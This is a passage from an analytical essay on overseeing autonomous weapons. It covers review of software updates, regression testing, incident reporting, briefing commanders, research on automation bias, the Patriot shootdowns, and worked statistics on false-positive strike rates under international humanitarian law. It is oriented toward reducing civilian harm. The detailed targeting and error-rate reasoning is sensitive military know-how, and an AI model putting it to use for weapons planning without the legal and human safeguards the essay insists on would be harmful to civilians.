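The changes in the last two rows are easy to overlook because they do not involve modifying the weapon. S.4697 would cover both by requiring a new review for any variant of an approved weapon whose algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "materially differ" from those already approved. The 2023 directive has a similar rule. Neither the bill nor the directive includes a new sensor in its list, although the bill separately calls for monitoring changes to a system's design.

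It matters who decides whether a difference is material, because a developer will tend to see each update as minor. Each may well be, but if ten updates in a row each raise the false-positive rate by a tenth, the rate ends up about 2.6 times as high as when the weapon was approved. The testing office should therefore compare every new version with both the one it replaces and the one that passed the trials.

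None of these checks works if the software can change without the force's knowledge. NSPM-11 requires contracts or other safeguards to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Good records also help a reviewer see quickly what an update has changed. According to Roberson and colleagues, Athena AI's developer can trace each neural network to its training data, its settings, its results on unseen footage and the requirements it had to pass.

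### Updating quickly without starting again

In a war, the munition's developer might want to issue new software every two weeks. At ten trials a day, repeating 299 trials of the order to break off would take 30 days, so testers would not finish with one version before the next arrived. The pressure on testers is growing. Guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect in September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). In November, a Pentagon memo set out to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

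Delay can also harm civilians. If version 4.3 corrects the error with high-sided trailers, the force must either use the worse version or do without the weapon until testing ends. S.4697 addresses this by requiring evidence, before fielding, that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The aim is to work out which trial results an update could have affected and repeat only those trials.

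**Regression tests** check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Directive 3000.09 requires them after software changes, with automated tools where feasible. The team could run versions 4.2 and 4.3 overnight on the same 15,000 stored images of civilian vehicles and check every image where their answers differ. Suppose they differ on 12 images, with the new version correcting ten errors and making two new ones. Its overall score improves, but the team would want to know whether the new errors involve ambulances. The test set should include every failure from earlier trials and from use in war. It cannot include a decoy that nobody has photographed, and testers must keep adding images that the developer has not seen.

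**Staged release** limits the harm from faults that the regression tests miss. The new version could first run on unarmed aircraft, or alongside the old version without controlling the weapon, while testers compare the two versions' choices. The force could then use it only with an operator confirming each strike, and later without confirmation in places where there are no civilians. Early stages produce too few encounters to establish a low failure rate, but they can reveal a gross fault before the software reaches every munition. Each stage with live weapons is a use of force, so it needs its own lawful basis even if it also serves as a test.

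When the need is urgent, an official can approve an update for a short period and a narrower set of conditions. The approval should lapse automatically, say after 60 days, unless the testers have completed the remaining trials. Otherwise, a temporary approval can easily become permanent because the people involved have more urgent work. The force should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

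**Incident reporting** then shows whether the approved figures hold in war. Crews should report wrong strikes, failures to break off and unexplained behaviour, even when nobody was hurt. They should also report how many munitions they launched, so that testers can calculate a failure rate. Suppose a force launches 200 munitions and each passes about ten tractors. At the approved limit of one wrong strike per 1,000 tractors passed, testers would expect about two wrong strikes. The chance of five or more would be only about one in twenty, so that many would be strong reason to doubt the approved figure.

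Investigators should not wait for repeated failures, because the first may reveal a fault that every copy of the weapon shares. A military testing office needs the authority to suspend a weapon, or its use in particular conditions, on evidence as limited as the two crashes that led to Waymo's recall.

Finding the incidents is harder, because the crew may be many kilometres from the strike and a commander has little incentive to report a civilian death. A force that looks only at the strikes its crews describe as failures will probably overestimate the weapon's performance. It would help to have the weapon transmit its logs, to check a sample of strikes by aerial photograph, and to take reports from local people seriously. S.4697 would also update protections for staff who report concerns about military AI.

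## Informing and training commanders and operators

The approval file for the munition on the farm road may run to hundreds of pages, and the commander who plans to use the munition may have only an hour to read it. Somebody has to write a summary the commander can act on, then check that the commander has understood it. The wording that states debated in the GGE in September required only that people be able to understand the weapon, which would leave that check to each armed force.

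### A one-page statement for the commander

Test reports usually give error rates per encounter, such as "at most 0.42% for tractors with trailers". But the commander has to decide about a whole search, in which dozens of tractors may pass. The statement below converts the rates per encounter into figures for a whole search. Its test results come from the approval file, and the other details are invented.

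| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Software 4.2 with camera B. Approval ends on 30 June |
| What it strikes | Two models of tracked troop carrier, one vehicle per munition |
| How it sees | A daylight camera, which dust and glare can blind |
| What it confuses | High-sided trailers. Both wrong choices in the trials involved them |
| Wrong strikes, if 40 tractors and no carriers pass | Without trailers: up to 1 search in 25. With trailers: up to 1 in 6 |
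| Missed carriers | In clear air: about 1 in 10. With a low sun facing the camera: about 1 in 3 |
| Not tested | Decoys, and cameras stored for more than two years |
| Do not use | At night, in snow, in visibility under 2 km or during the harvest |
| Signs of malfunction | It leaves its boundary, sends no status signal for 10 seconds or turns towards a vehicle off the road |
| How to stop it | Order it to break off at least 5 seconds before impact. This failed once in 473 trials |
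| If the radio link fails | It should disarm itself. Treat it as unexploded ordnance |

"Up to" marks an upper confidence bound, so the true rate is probably lower. The page leaves out the overall accuracy figure because a commander who saw it might stop reading. It also gives risks as counts. Research cited in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) shows that people understand "1 out of 10" better than a percentage, especially if they are not comfortable with numbers.

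The testing office should try out the page before issuing it. It could give the page to ten officers who have never seen the munition, describe three roads with different traffic, and ask how likely a wrong strike is on each. If several officers' estimates are far off, the office should rewrite the page.

### What the operator needs as well

The commander needs the error rates because only the commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. An operator who prepares and watches the munition needs less of that and more practical detail:

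- how to confirm that the munition carries the approved software and the right map boundary;
- what normal flight looks like on the display, so that abnormal flight stands out;
- how long the munition takes to respond to an order, and when it is too late to give one;
- whom to tell after a failure, and how to save the log.

In a small unit, one person may do both jobs and need all of it.

Commanders and operators also need to know what any confidence score on the display means. A score of 0.9 usually measures how closely an image matches the target profile. They can take it to mean that nine out of ten such images show troop carriers only if testers have confirmed this. Roberson and colleagues include the meaning of confidence scores among the things users of Athena AI must learn, along with when to trust the system and when to cross-check it.

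### How people respond to advice from a machine

Most research on whether people trust machines too much or too little concerns software that advises a person. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person practised on five pictures of aircraft and then classified ten more as friendly or enemy, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

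People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is right. The respondents had classified barely half of the practice aircraft correctly, so many had good reason to want help.

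People who train for war seem less likely to switch to a wrong answer when an AI advises them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

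The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. Those figures probably overstate their distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice merely confirmed the cadet's earlier answer. It covers 516 of the cadets' rounds, roughly the total number of easier rounds in which they had AI advice. The comparison also cannot show that West Point's training caused any difference between the groups, because the cadets volunteered and took the survey three years after the public did.

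Another military sample showed no sign of blind trust in software. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the lawyer Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when many civilians were at risk. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

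In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets in Australia short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot the stranger, who might be carrying a rifle or a camera. Some films had labels imitating Athena AI's, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, although a sample of 81 could miss a moderate effect.

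The Australian cadets could see the rifle or the camera for themselves, but Gardony and colleagues tested what happens when people cannot see so well. They put 36 American soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results of 29. Each soldier had to identify an approaching figure as friend or enemy from its camouflage, which in some rounds blended the two sides' patterns. The display showed either a plain box around the figure or a live threat estimate above it. When the patterns were not blended and the soldiers saw only the plain box, they were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, a mistake that can kill friendly troops if the figure is a friend. The estimate removed that caution for unblended figures that started far away. About 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" answers for those figures were wrong with the plain box and 33% with an estimate shown as a row of dots, though the margins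 of error are wide and overlap.

People thus appear to rely on a machine most when their own view is poor. The user of an autonomous weapon often cannot see the target, so reassuring results from people who could check the machine's advice may not apply. The form of the error also changes, because the user is not asked to accept a recommendation about each vehicle. The user may launch too readily, or may watch the munition turn towards a tractor and do nothing, assuming that it has detected something the user has not. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment could not measure such failures to act.

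### Whether disclosure improves decisions

Kahn and colleagues told some cadets that the aid had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still undergoing both. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the aid was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. But the aid described as well tested was no more accurate, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct. The result shows that a label can change how much people trust an aid, but not that it improves their decisions. Carelessly labelling a weapon "fully tested" on its data sheet could therefore do serious harm by leading operators to trust it too much.

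Live displays of confidence have helped little so far. The estimates that Gardony and colleagues displayed removed the soldiers' caution about some distant figures and barely changed the overall error rate. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had civilians steer a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid that gave the right direction 87.5% of the time. Displaying the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. People who were told beforehand which factors the aid considered did better than those in an earlier study, but the researchers had also changed the aid between the two studies, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

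Explanations can also mislead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who read a written explanation trusted the AI 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Among people with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap between trust in software and trust in officers, but that result alone doesn't show whether participants became better at rejecting bad targets.

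None of these experiments gave people a measured error rate for the conditions they faced, so they do not show that the one-page statement would improve decisions. The case for the statement rests on the commander's duty to weigh expected civilian harm, which nobody can estimate without error rates. The evidence does suggest putting the information in the briefing before launch, when there is time to think about it, and being wary of adding another number to the operator's screen. Armed forces could cheaply test whether the statement changes decisions by giving it to half of the officers in an exercise and comparing which attacks each half approves.

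### Training people to predict the weapon

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says states should train users to understand a system's capabilities and limitations. Attending a course does not show that users have this understanding. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) sets the more useful standard that people working with an AI system should be able to predict its behaviour.

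An instructor can test whether a trainee understands how a munition behaves by using cases from recorded trials that the trainee has never seen. Suppose the instructor describes the road, weather and traffic for each of 40 searches and asks what the munition will do. If it behaved properly in 30 of them, a trainee who always predicts success scores 75% without understanding anything. The instructor should therefore mark the ten failures separately. A trainee who guesses on those has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right. The instructor should also set a pass mark for the other 30 cases, because otherwise a trainee could pass by predicting failure every time.

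Some cases should combine conditions that the course covered only separately, such as dust and a low sun. Others should go beyond anything the testers tried, and in those the right answer is not to launch, because nobody knows how the weapon would perform.

Crews also need to experience failures in training, because exercises in which the munition always works can build too much trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

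In the collision experiment, too, participants followed the aid less on hard problems, where it failed more often and they lost trust in it. But people can also overreact to errors. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that users often underestimate an imperfect aid because they expected it to be perfect. An instructor who makes the munition fail in one flight in five to give crews enough practice should tell them afterwards how rare such failures really are.

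The final test should require crews to recognise and stop a wrong dive near the end of a long shift, with the radio busy, rather than in a classroom when they are rested. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, which tested people looking for undersea threats with an automatic cueing aid, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

### The Patriot shootdowns and the Minab strike

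During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that favoured automatic settings.

In a 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, Britain's Ministry of Defence reported that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a threat to the battery's own radar. The criteria for that class covered many missiles from around the world and were so broad that a Tornado returning to base met them. The battery received no friendly identification signal, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had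 focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. In the second case, the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises before the Tornado was shot down. The one-page statement is meant to give crews this kind of information. In two lines, it could have warned that the software can mistake aircraft for missiles and that a missing signal does not prove an aircraft is hostile. Those warnings might not have saved the Tornado in the minute available, but they would have given the crew a reason to hesitate.

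Teaching crews to distrust their equipment is not a solution, because they may then reject correct information. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Dietterich, citing Paul Scharre, reports that the US Navy then adopted the practices of high-reliability organisations on its Aegis cruisers. Such organisations study near misses, treat a long run without failures as a warning that they are not looking hard enough for problems, and let any member of the team halt operations.

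The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is a different kind of case, because people chose the targets with the help of software. It killed about 120 children. American forces reportedly relied heavily in that war on the Maven Smart System, which, according to Kahn and colleagues, cuts a process that used to take hours or days to minutes. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much the software contributed. If the intelligence was out of date, even a perfectly accurate recognition program would not have helped, and users would have needed to know the age of the data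 as well as the error rate.

### Time pressure and limits built into the weapon

One objection to providing error rates is that people in combat have no time to use them. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot who also supervises several drones. If the drones' software rapidly produces a list of targets, the pilot may be too rushed to notice that one is a civilian aircraft. A page of error rates would not help that pilot, and even a well-trained pilot might miss the mistake.

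Commanders can do most of their thinking before they use a system. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials, and then set out what it may do. Simulators would slow down a fast system so that people could examine each decision, and speed up one that does very little for weeks at sea. Devitt presents this as a method still to be developed and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for it.

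Engineers can then build many of the limits into the weapon. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* mentions systems under development that let operators define the set of targets and a "kill box", the area where the weapon may strike. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, which discusses software that advises people, argues that precautions outside the human operator are possible and sometimes necessary. The munition could be designed not to arm during the harvest, after its approval has expired or when a light sensor reads too low. Its launch software could also require the commander to enter the number of tractors with trailers they expect. If the commander enters 40, the software would display "up to 1 wrong strike in 6 searches" and require a second officer to agree.

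This answers the objection well, but only for conditions that a device can measure or that depend on the date. The munition cannot detect whether this year's harvest has started early, and someone still has to set the boundaries of the permitted area correctly. The commander must also know which locks exist. If the munition does not arm, a crew that does not know about the light sensor may assume there is a fault and try to work around it.

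Stopping a munition in its final seconds is the hardest case, since no briefing can prepare an operator to do it. Dietterich advises against deploying AI where the people around it cannot handle its errors. His example is face recognition at 15 public events in South Wales, where police caught 234 wanted people but had 2,451 false alarms. He thinks staff with time to check each alarm could cope with that, but an officer facing an armed suspect could not. The same reasoning applies to the munition's operator. If ordinary crews in trials usually fail to notice, more than 5 seconds before impact, that the munition is diving at the wrong target, the official who approves the weapon should not count the ability to call off the attack as a safeguard.

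## Deciding whether to activate the weapon in a given attack

Where crews cannot reliably stop a wrong strike in its last seconds, civilians' safety depends on the commander's decision before activation. The weapon has already been approved, and testers have measured its error rates, but under other conditions. The commander must estimate how those rates apply at the place and time of the attack, and decide whether the attack would be lawful.

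### Comparing the place with the tests

The commander can begin by checking the planned attack against each condition of use and writing down every difference. Some differences are harder to notice than snow on the ground. For example, a quarry near the road may have started using tracked excavators, which the trials never included and which the weapon may mistake for troop carriers.

The commander also has to estimate what else could trigger a strike. Aerial pictures of the road at the same hour on earlier days give a rough count of the traffic, and someone who knows the district can say when the market opens or the school bus runs. Counting each type of vehicle separately helps, because error rates differ between types.

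These counts soon go out of date. The ICRC reads the rules on precautions as requiring planners to keep collecting information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

### How a 1% error rate can make a third of the strikes wrong

In this invented example, a drone searches for enemy troop carriers and has enough missiles to strike every vehicle it selects, unlike the munition on the farm road, which strikes only once. In trials, the drone selected 95% of the troop carriers and 1% of the civilian vehicles it met. Suppose that it meets each vehicle once, its errors are independent and its missiles never miss.

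In a district with 10 carriers and 500 civilian vehicles, the average result would be:

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 strikes on carriers
- 500 × 0.01 = 5 strikes on civilian vehicles

About 34% of the strikes (5 out of 14.5) would therefore be wrong, even though the drone selects only 1% of civilian vehicles. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, because the share of strikes that are wrong also depends on how many civilian vehicles there are for each carrier.

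With only 20 civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrong strikes falls to 0.2, but the chance of at least one is still 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. If fog raises the false-positive rate to 5%, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

A briefer could describe the risk in the same clear-weather attack as a 1% chance that each civilian vehicle is struck, about a 2% chance that each strike is wrong (0.2 out of 9.7 expected strikes), or an 18% chance of at least one wrong strike in the whole operation. All three figures are correct, and the commander should ask for all of them.

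The Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 had a much more extreme base-rate problem. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), they engaged nine enemy missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. They also mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, which is only about once per 20,000 flights but still two wrong engagements for nine right ones. The board noted that the 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The batteries' largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, and the board recommended giving operators more control.

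The drone's 1% error rate is also an estimate. If it comes from 3 errors in 300 encounters, the upper confidence bound is about 2.6%, and the chance of a wrong strike among 20 civilian vehicles could be as high as 41%. If it comes from 30 errors in 3,000 encounters, the bound is about 1.4%, and the chance could be as high as about 25%. The commander should calculate with both the observed rate and the bound, because more civilians could be hit than expected if the observed rate is too low. In the district with 500 civilian vehicles, a true rate of 2.6% would mean about 13 wrong strikes and fewer than 10 right ones.

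### Changes before the weapon stops

The commander can include some foreseeable changes in the calculation. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of fog throughout the search, the overall chance of a wrong strike among 20 civilian vehicles is 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 64%, or about 32%. Launching earlier, before fog is likely, would lower that chance towards 18%.

The attack itself also changes conditions at the scene. After the first strike, drivers may queue behind the wreck or stop to help survivors, and smoke may drift across the camera's view. A traffic count taken before the attack may therefore no longer be useful.

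Civilians can enter the target area after a weapon is released, even if the weapon reaches its target quickly. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties and includes this as one of its categories of error. A drone that searches for two hours gives civilians much more time to enter the area.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) conclude that in all but the most static and predictable settings, users must be able to supervise the weapon and intervene if there is a clear risk that their planning assumptions will stop holding.

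### Choosing limits on area, time and strikes

Suppose all ten carriers and only 20 civilian vehicles will use one approach road during a two-hour period. The table compares several plans, assuming steady traffic, with carriers and civilian vehicles arriving in random order.

| Plan | Civilian vehicles met | Average strikes on carriers | Chance of at least one wrong strike | Same chance at the upper bound of 2.6% |
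|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, all day | 500 | 9.5 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Approach road, two hours | 20 | 9.5 | 18% | 41% |
| Approach road, one hour | 10 | 4.75 | 10% | 23% |
| Approach road, two hours, at most four strikes | Up to 20 | 3.9 | 7% | 18% |

Restricting the area helps most here because it excludes civilian vehicles without excluding any carriers, which reduces the share of strikes that are wrong from 34% to 2%. Halving the search time on the approach road excludes the same proportion of carriers and civilian vehicles, so each strike is as likely to be wrong as before. Two one-hour searches have the same total risk as one two-hour search, unless the commander checks the road again in between and cancels the second search if traffic has increased.

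Limiting the number of strikes caps the harm but does not make each strike more accurate. If the drone could make only four strikes in the whole district, the expected number of wrong strikes would fall from 5 to about 1.3, but the chance of at least one would still be about 81%.

Time matters more if the drone circles and meets the same vehicles repeatedly. If it looks at a tractor five times, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one error is about 5%, as high as in fog. If the error comes from the tractor's shape, further looks may add little risk, because the software will probably give the same answer each time. The commander needs to know whether the errors found in trials were independent or came from features of the vehicle that stay the same between looks.

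### Considering other ways to attack

The commander should compare the drone with other available means of attack. If an operator had to confirm each strike, and trials had shown that operators reject four out of five wrong selections, the effective false-positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.2%. The chance of a wrong strike among the 20 vehicles would then be about 4%. Confirmation takes time and a working radio link, so the commander might lose some carriers.

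The ICRC says the duty to take precautions may require choosing an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not. In its view, a technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not by itself fulfil that duty. The rules on precautions also cover the choice of target. If bombing an empty bridge would stop the carriers for as long as the commander needs, with less danger to civilians, the commander should attack the bridge instead.

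General claims that machines are more accurate than people give a commander little help with this decision. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that autonomous weapons would avoid human biases and negative emotions. It argues that comparing humans with autonomous weapons in this way is flawed, and it disputes the claim that the weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy. The commander needs to compare the particular drone with the particular crew or missile that could replace it. Sometimes the drone will be the better choice, for example if the only alternative is to shell a village beside the road.

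### Whether expected errors make the attack unlawful

On the ICRC's reading, activating the weapon is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. By that standard, the search of the whole district is clearly unlawful, because it is expected to result in five strikes on civilian vehicles.

The case of the approach road is less clear. A wrong strike there is unlikely but foreseeable, and the ICRC does not say what probability counts as a reasonable expectation. Its demand that every possible strike be lawful suggests that 18% is far too high. Taken literally, that demand would rule out any weapon with a known false-positive rate wherever it might meet civilian vehicles. Such a rule would be close to the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether.

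*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes a different view, using the example of an anti-tank weapon that may also strike some of the heavy construction vehicles in the area. Wood argues that this attack can still be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no available weapon is more discriminating, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. He questions whether a wrong strike would violate the principle of distinction, since the weapon is not an agent and the commander directed it at a military objective. He accepts that less predictable systems will have fewer permissible uses, and would judge whether a weapon is predictable enough for each particular mission.

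His argument works better for an enemy command centre in a known building, where the attacker can identify the military objective, than for a road. On the road, the commander has chosen only a class of vehicle and a place to look for it, whereas Article 51(4) requires attackers to direct an attack at a *specific* military objective. The commander's case is stronger if a reconnaissance flight has just seen a column of carriers and the drone searches only that stretch of road.

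Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, challenges the ICRC's view that the user can make all the legal assessments before activation. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object selected, which nobody has identified when the drone takes off. The commander therefore cannot finish verifying targets by then, or complete any proportionality assessment that depends on verification. Some of this work must happen after activation, and Sari examines how people and machines might share it. On this account, the false-positive rate partly measures how well the duty to verify is carried out.

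Lawyers have long disputed how much doubt an attacker may have about a target. Additional Protocol I requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that people are civilians and that objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, are not in military use. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue from state practice that attackers may sometimes strike despite some doubt. They leave the judgement to a reasonable commander in the particular situation rather than setting a threshold.

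In one of their examples, an attacker using an infrared sensor is unsure whether a vehicle is military or civilian. Activating the drone in the district is like firing at a series of such vehicles, each with a 1 in 3 chance of being civilian. A reasonable commander would almost certainly not do that. On the approach road the chance is about 1 in 50, so activating the drone there is easier to defend. But an attacker who is unsure about one vehicle can often look again, whereas the drone's commander accepts the uncertainty about every vehicle in advance.

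The disagreement is partly about the purpose of IHL. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac explain that some states and experts think it regulates only the effects of military action, while others think it also requires people to make certain judgements. A low error rate matters much more on the first view than on the second.

The commander can reject the wider search without resolving this dispute. The drone can reach the same ten carriers on the approach road while endangering 20 civilian vehicles instead of 500, so the duty to minimise civilian harm rules out searching the whole district. Wood's approach could permit the narrower attack if the carriers are important enough and no safer method is available, but the ICRC's would probably forbid it.

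### Mistakes and known risks

Hathaway and Khan point out that there is no international law of "mistakes" as such. Several international courts have found, though not consistently, that recklessness can satisfy the criminal intent required for a war crime. Recklessness means, roughly, going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. A commander who launches the drone in fog after reading that the chance of a wrong strike is 64% has knowingly taken a risk, so calling the result an unforeseeable accident would be misleading. Taking that risk does not prove a crime, but the calculation could become evidence.

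This might tempt commanders to avoid the calculation, but ignorance is a poor legal defence because the ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing what could trigger it. A written calculation also protects a commander who chose sensible limits but was unlucky.

States are responsible for such errors too. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a state remains responsible for the effects of autonomous weapons because a commander authorises their use. It attributes the difficulties in assigning responsibility to older weaknesses in IHL, including its unclear treatment of mistakes, rather than to artificial intelligence. Hathaway and Khan, who draw on assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, find that some errors recur predictably. Hathaway favours emphasising the state's duty to correct the systems that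 cause these errors, in proposals for reform to which Khan did not contribute. If the drone keeps striking one type of tractor, for example, punishing each commander will not correct the software.

### What numbers cannot settle

A proportionality assessment requires more than comparing 9.5 carriers with 0.2 civilian vehicles, even if every figure is right. The military advantage is greater if the carriers are about to break through a weak line than if they have run out of fuel, and a wrong strike may kill one farmer on a tractor or forty people on a bus. Boulanin and colleagues observe that neither civilian harm nor military advantage is easy to quantify, and that no fixed ratio relates them. Schmitt and Schauss use formulae to show how the factors in a targeting decision interact, but warn against treating the formulae as mechanical calculations.

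The arithmetic also counts every strike on a carrier as correct. A carrier taking wounded soldiers to hospital under a red cross may look like any other to the drone's camera, but attacking it would normally be unlawful. The 9.5 is therefore not the number of lawful strikes. A calculation like this can show that an attack is too dangerous, but not that it is lawful.

### Activating, restricting or refusing

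The commander can activate the drone as planned if the conditions match the trials, the risk is acceptable even at the upper bound, and no feasible change would reduce civilian harm. More often, some change is feasible, and the order should include it:

> The drone may search the approach road from 05:00 to 07:00 and make no more than four strikes. An observer will count civilian vehicles at both ends. The search must end if fog forms or contact with the observer is lost, and in any case before a twenty-first civilian vehicle enters the road.

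The last condition turns the estimate of 20 civilian vehicles into a limit. It works only if the drone responds to the order to stop and the observer can see every entrance to the road.

When no test results fit the situation, using the rate from the nearest trial conditions would be a guess. The commander can instead start from the acceptable risk and work out what evidence would support it. To keep the chance of wrongly striking any of 20 civilian vehicles at or below 5%, the false-positive rate must be no higher than about 1 in 400. Showing that with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,200 encounters with civilian vehicles in similar conditions without a wrong selection.

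An unarmed flight over the road could reveal a gross fault, such as selecting every third lorry, but could not show that the drone is safe enough to arm. Even if the drone passes 59 civilian vehicles without selecting any, the upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 5%, the same as its rate in fog.

Without better evidence, the commander can have an operator examine and approve each target, wait until observers can confirm that the road is clear of civilians and will stay clear, or use another weapon if one is available. If none of these is possible, the commander should not activate the drone, even if that lets the carriers through.
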